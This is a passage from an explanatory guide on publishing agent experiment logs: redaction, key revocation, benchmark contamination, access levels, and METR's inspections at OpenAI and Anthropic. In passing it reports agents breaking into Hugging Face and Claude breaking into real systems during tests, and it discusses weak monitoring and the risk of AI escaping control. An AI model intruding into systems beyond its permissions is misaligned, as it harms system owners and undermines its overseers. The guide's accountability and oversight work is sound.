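However, anyone who knows one real price can divide to find the factor and then recover all the others. Publishing the shop's exact profit can also reveal the factor. If the sales and the other costs are public, readers can work out the total the shop paid its suppliers and compare it with the disguised total. A team therefore has to choose between publishing disguised prices and publishing an exact profit. For the shop, the profit matters more, so the team should publish it and replace the individual prices with labels such as `[PRICE 14]`.

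Prices also go out of date. A supplier that refuses to have its prices published in March may not mind a year later, so the team should ask for permission to publish them later before the experiment starts. Even a partner's name can be sensitive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, left some search terms out of a report on an incident at OpenAI because they named outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident.

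### Passwords and keys

There is no good reason to release a working password, because thieves can use it and readers learn almost nothing from it. In its *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for paid access to public models and spent a substantial amount of credits. METR doesn't say the key came from a log, but a key in a public log would be easier to steal than most.

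The team should revoke every password and key that the agent could reach before searching the log for them and replacing them there. Software can miss a key inside encoded text, a password-reset link or a screenshot of a settings page, but a revoked key is useless to anyone who finds it. AI Digest also removes the addresses of the servers that its agents run on, which makes sense while the machines are still in use.

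AI Digest replaces each secret with the same marker, but numbered labels such as `[LOGIN 1]` and `[ACCESS KEY 2]` preserve more evidence. These labels would show readers of the App Store experiment's log that the agent found an access key instead of its earlier login details, which they might miss if both had the same marker.

### Test answers that could enter training data

If a benchmark's answers appear in a public log, they may end up in the training data of later models, whose scores will then partly reflect memory. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 100-question test. If it has seen the answers to 20 of the questions and gets all of those right, its expected score is

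20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68

A team that runs a benchmark has good reason to withhold logs until it retires the benchmark. It can also put a canary string, a long random code, in every file so that developers can search their training data for the code and remove those files. This works only if developers run the search and people who copy the log keep the code.

A field experiment rarely has an answer key, so protecting one is rarely a good reason to keep the log private. If the shop's team wants to test future models on refund requests, it would do better to publish the 31 real ones and invent others for the test. Keeping the real requests secret would mean cutting them from the public log, and they are among the steps readers most need to see.

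### Five levels of access

A team can release different parts of a record at different levels.

| Level | What an outsider gets | What they can check | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | The public files | Any count, quotation or sequence of events in them | That the team left out nothing important |
| Gated access | Fuller files, under conditions | The same, with details that the public version lacks | That the team doesn't turn away critics |
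| Analysis run by the data holder | Results from the outsider's own program | Counts and comparisons that they thought of in advance | That the team ran the program on the real log |
| On-site inspection | A view of the originals | Whether excerpts are typical and whether redactions hide anything important | That they saw everything relevant |
| Aggregates only | Totals and averages | Whether the figures agree with each other | Almost everything else |

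With an open log, anyone can check the claim that the shop's agent resolved 87% of complaints. They can read the complaints, count 40 resolved out of 46 or 50, and invite others to repeat the count. AgentLogs works this way. However, the team can never take an open release back.

With gated access, an approved researcher can do the same count on messages that still include their telling details. Other readers then have to trust the researcher, who can't publish those messages. Gated access also lets the team choose its own examiners, so it should have outsiders decide on applications and publish how many they refused and why. Access conditions are also hard to enforce. AI Digest's applicants promise not to train models on the data, but AI Digest would struggle to notice if one did.

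A holder-run analysis, in which the team runs an outsider's program on the full log, works well for narrow questions. For example, the program could list every promised refund and look for a matching payment. It can first compute the log's hash and compare it with the one outside researchers received on the last night of the run. This check shows whether the team used the wrong file by mistake, but it can't detect invented results. Someone must also read the output before the team releases it, because the program could print customers' names by accident or on purpose.

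Publishing only aggregates protects secrets best but lets readers check the least. Richards and colleagues note that Microsoft researchers studied 13.5 million conversations with coding agents but published only aggregates. Masters and colleagues describe a case in which the same model, LLaMA-65B, scored 63.7 on a test of general knowledge with one group's software and 48.8 with another's. Neither group published the prompts and answers, so nobody else could recompute either score under the other group's scoring rule. Similarly, if the shop published only "87%", readers couldn't discover that four complaints were missing.

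### Six days at OpenAI

On-site inspection suits material that a company won't let leave its offices. METR used it to examine the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in detail. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, mostly with the help of AI agents.

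The original plan was for two days. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search, including some from the earlier set.

The investigators then checked the new set against a separate record by taking 100 random messages that agents had sent each other and looking for the senders among the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in the set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. Visitors to the pottery shop could do the same by picking 100 lines from the mail server's delivery record and looking for each one in the log.

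OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 pieces of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty to be published, citing its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others in curly brackets to keep readers from mistaking its words for the model's. Readers can follow the story from a paraphrase, but they can't judge the model's tone or exact wording.

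The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. This helps readers who can't see the missing material, because someone who has seen it tells them whether it matters. But the statement covers only the questions that METR investigated. OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions, which didn't include whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its own investigation was any good.

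### When withheld evidence changes the conclusion

Withheld evidence can change a reviewer's conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had no transcripts and relied only on the internal version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

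Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold those examples, but someone who read only the public version would have thought better of the monitoring than someone who read both versions. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions.

In the next review, in October, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with far more access to internal data. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions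 hard even to describe.

The redaction statement for this assessment is much less reassuring than the one for OpenAI. According to it, readers can't retrace the argument and have to rely mainly on METR's judgement. The difference makes both statements more believable, because a redaction statement would be useless if investigators could publish it only when it was favourable.

### Investigators who depend on an invitation

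In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them report their evidence and conclusions. On 15 October it announced that METR staff would get access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but it also decides what belongs in each category. A neutral person would be a better judge of that.

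Gyges (2026) doubts that any such arrangement can work, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

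METR's account of its work at OpenAI supports part of this criticism. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free credits for the analysis, which ran on an OpenAI model. METR also admits that it depends on good relationships with companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. These concerns affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

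On the other hand, METR does publish unwelcome findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also told readers that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. Softer wording and unasked questions, which are hard for readers to detect, are probably a greater danger than an organisation writing only what its hosts want. It seems reasonable to trust such a report's account of what happened but to be more careful about what it leaves out.

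Preparing data for outsiders can also expose a company's own mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during tests, and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic might not have looked again without the request for transcripts.

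Even if a fully independent inspector reviews the logs, most readers still can't check the evidence. Cotra (2026), who worked on the OpenAI investigation but writes in a personal capacity, makes this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that AI systems escape human control, and argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. The same applies to field experiments, where researchers still disagree about how to count a human intervention. An inspector's verdict that an agent was "largely autonomous" is therefore much less useful than a list of what people did.

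Inspection should therefore supplement an open log rather than replace it. If the shop's team invites inspectors, it should agree on the terms before day 1. The inspectors should draw their own random sample of steps, and the team should have no veto. The team may ask them to remove names and confidential prices, and an outsider should settle any dispute. The inspectors should always be free to tell readers whether the missing material mattered.

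### A release plan for the pottery shop

The shop closes on 30 November 2026 and the team plans to publish in March 2027, after customers have had time to ask for removal. This is what happens to each part of the record:

| Part of the record | Treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 steps, with customers' messages rewritten | Open | Readers need them to check almost any claim |
| System prompt, tool definitions and scaffold code | Open | The shop has closed, so nobody can exploit its rules |
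| Memory changes, interventions and outages, without personal details | Open | They show who or what caused an action |
| Customers' payments and refunds, under pseudonyms | Open | They show whether the money arrived |
| Suppliers' prices | Gated until March 2028, then open | The team promised a year of secrecy |
| Customers' messages with only names and contact details replaced | Gated | Other details could identify people |
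| Screenshots and saved web pages, after blurring | Gated | Blurring can miss things, and other people own the pages |
| Original requests with encrypted reasoning, names replaced | Gated | A rerun may need them |
| List that links names to pseudonyms | Private, destroyed in March 2032 | The team needs it to handle removal requests |
| Passwords, keys and health details without consent | Destroyed | They are dangerous, or the team has no right to keep them |
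| Screen video | Destroyed | It costs too much to store |

Two rows depend on promises the team has to make early. The suppliers have to agree to the delayed release of their prices. The notice to customers has to mention the approved researchers, because a customer who accepts publication "with other identifying details removed" hasn't agreed to let those researchers read her message about the county bread prize.

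AI Digest deletes the encrypted data attached to its models' reasoning and considers it unusable outside the original call. The shop keeps such data for possible reruns, since deleting it would save little space.

A short file at the top of the release describes the rest:

```
name           pottery-shop-run
version        1.0, released 15 March 2027; never edited in place
hash           a41d... (covers all open files)
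schema         SCHEMA.md: meaning, unit and time zone of each field,
               and what a blank or a label such as [PRICE 14] means
changelogs     RUN-CHANGES.md: prompts, tools, models and scaffold,
               day 1 to day 30
               DATA-CHANGES.md: differences between releases
drops          DROPS.md: everything left out, and why
licence        code: MIT
               data: free to copy, quote and analyse; no identifying
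               people; no training of AI models
gated files    apply to access@...; answer within three weeks
removal        write to privacy@...; answer within one month
```

Readers can use the first changelog to see why the agent's behaviour changed during the run, and the second to see why two researchers who downloaded different versions get different counts.

The licence prevents some useful work, such as training a model to spot false claims about refunds. If its provider allows it, a team could instead release its own text under CC BY 4.0. A team can't license rights it doesn't have, so copied web pages stay in the gated files whichever licence it chooses.

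Each item in `DROPS.md` states what readers can no longer check:

```
left out       suppliers' prices, shown as [PRICE 1] to [PRICE 214]
reason         promise to suppliers, made before day 1
who can see    approved researchers now; everyone from March 2028
effect         readers of the open files can't check whether the
               agent chose the cheaper offer
```

Two researchers from other institutions decide who gets the gated files. Every six months the team publishes the number of applications and refusals, with the reasons. Approved researchers may publish what they like about the shop as long as they protect the names and prices. They follow the same rule as the inspectors about disclosing what they had to leave out.

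Removal requests should go to a shared mailbox, because the student who set up the shop may have left by 2029. If a request leads to version 1.1, the team takes 1.0 offline but leaves its hash and drops manifest online, so a paper based on 1.0 still points to a release readers can identify.
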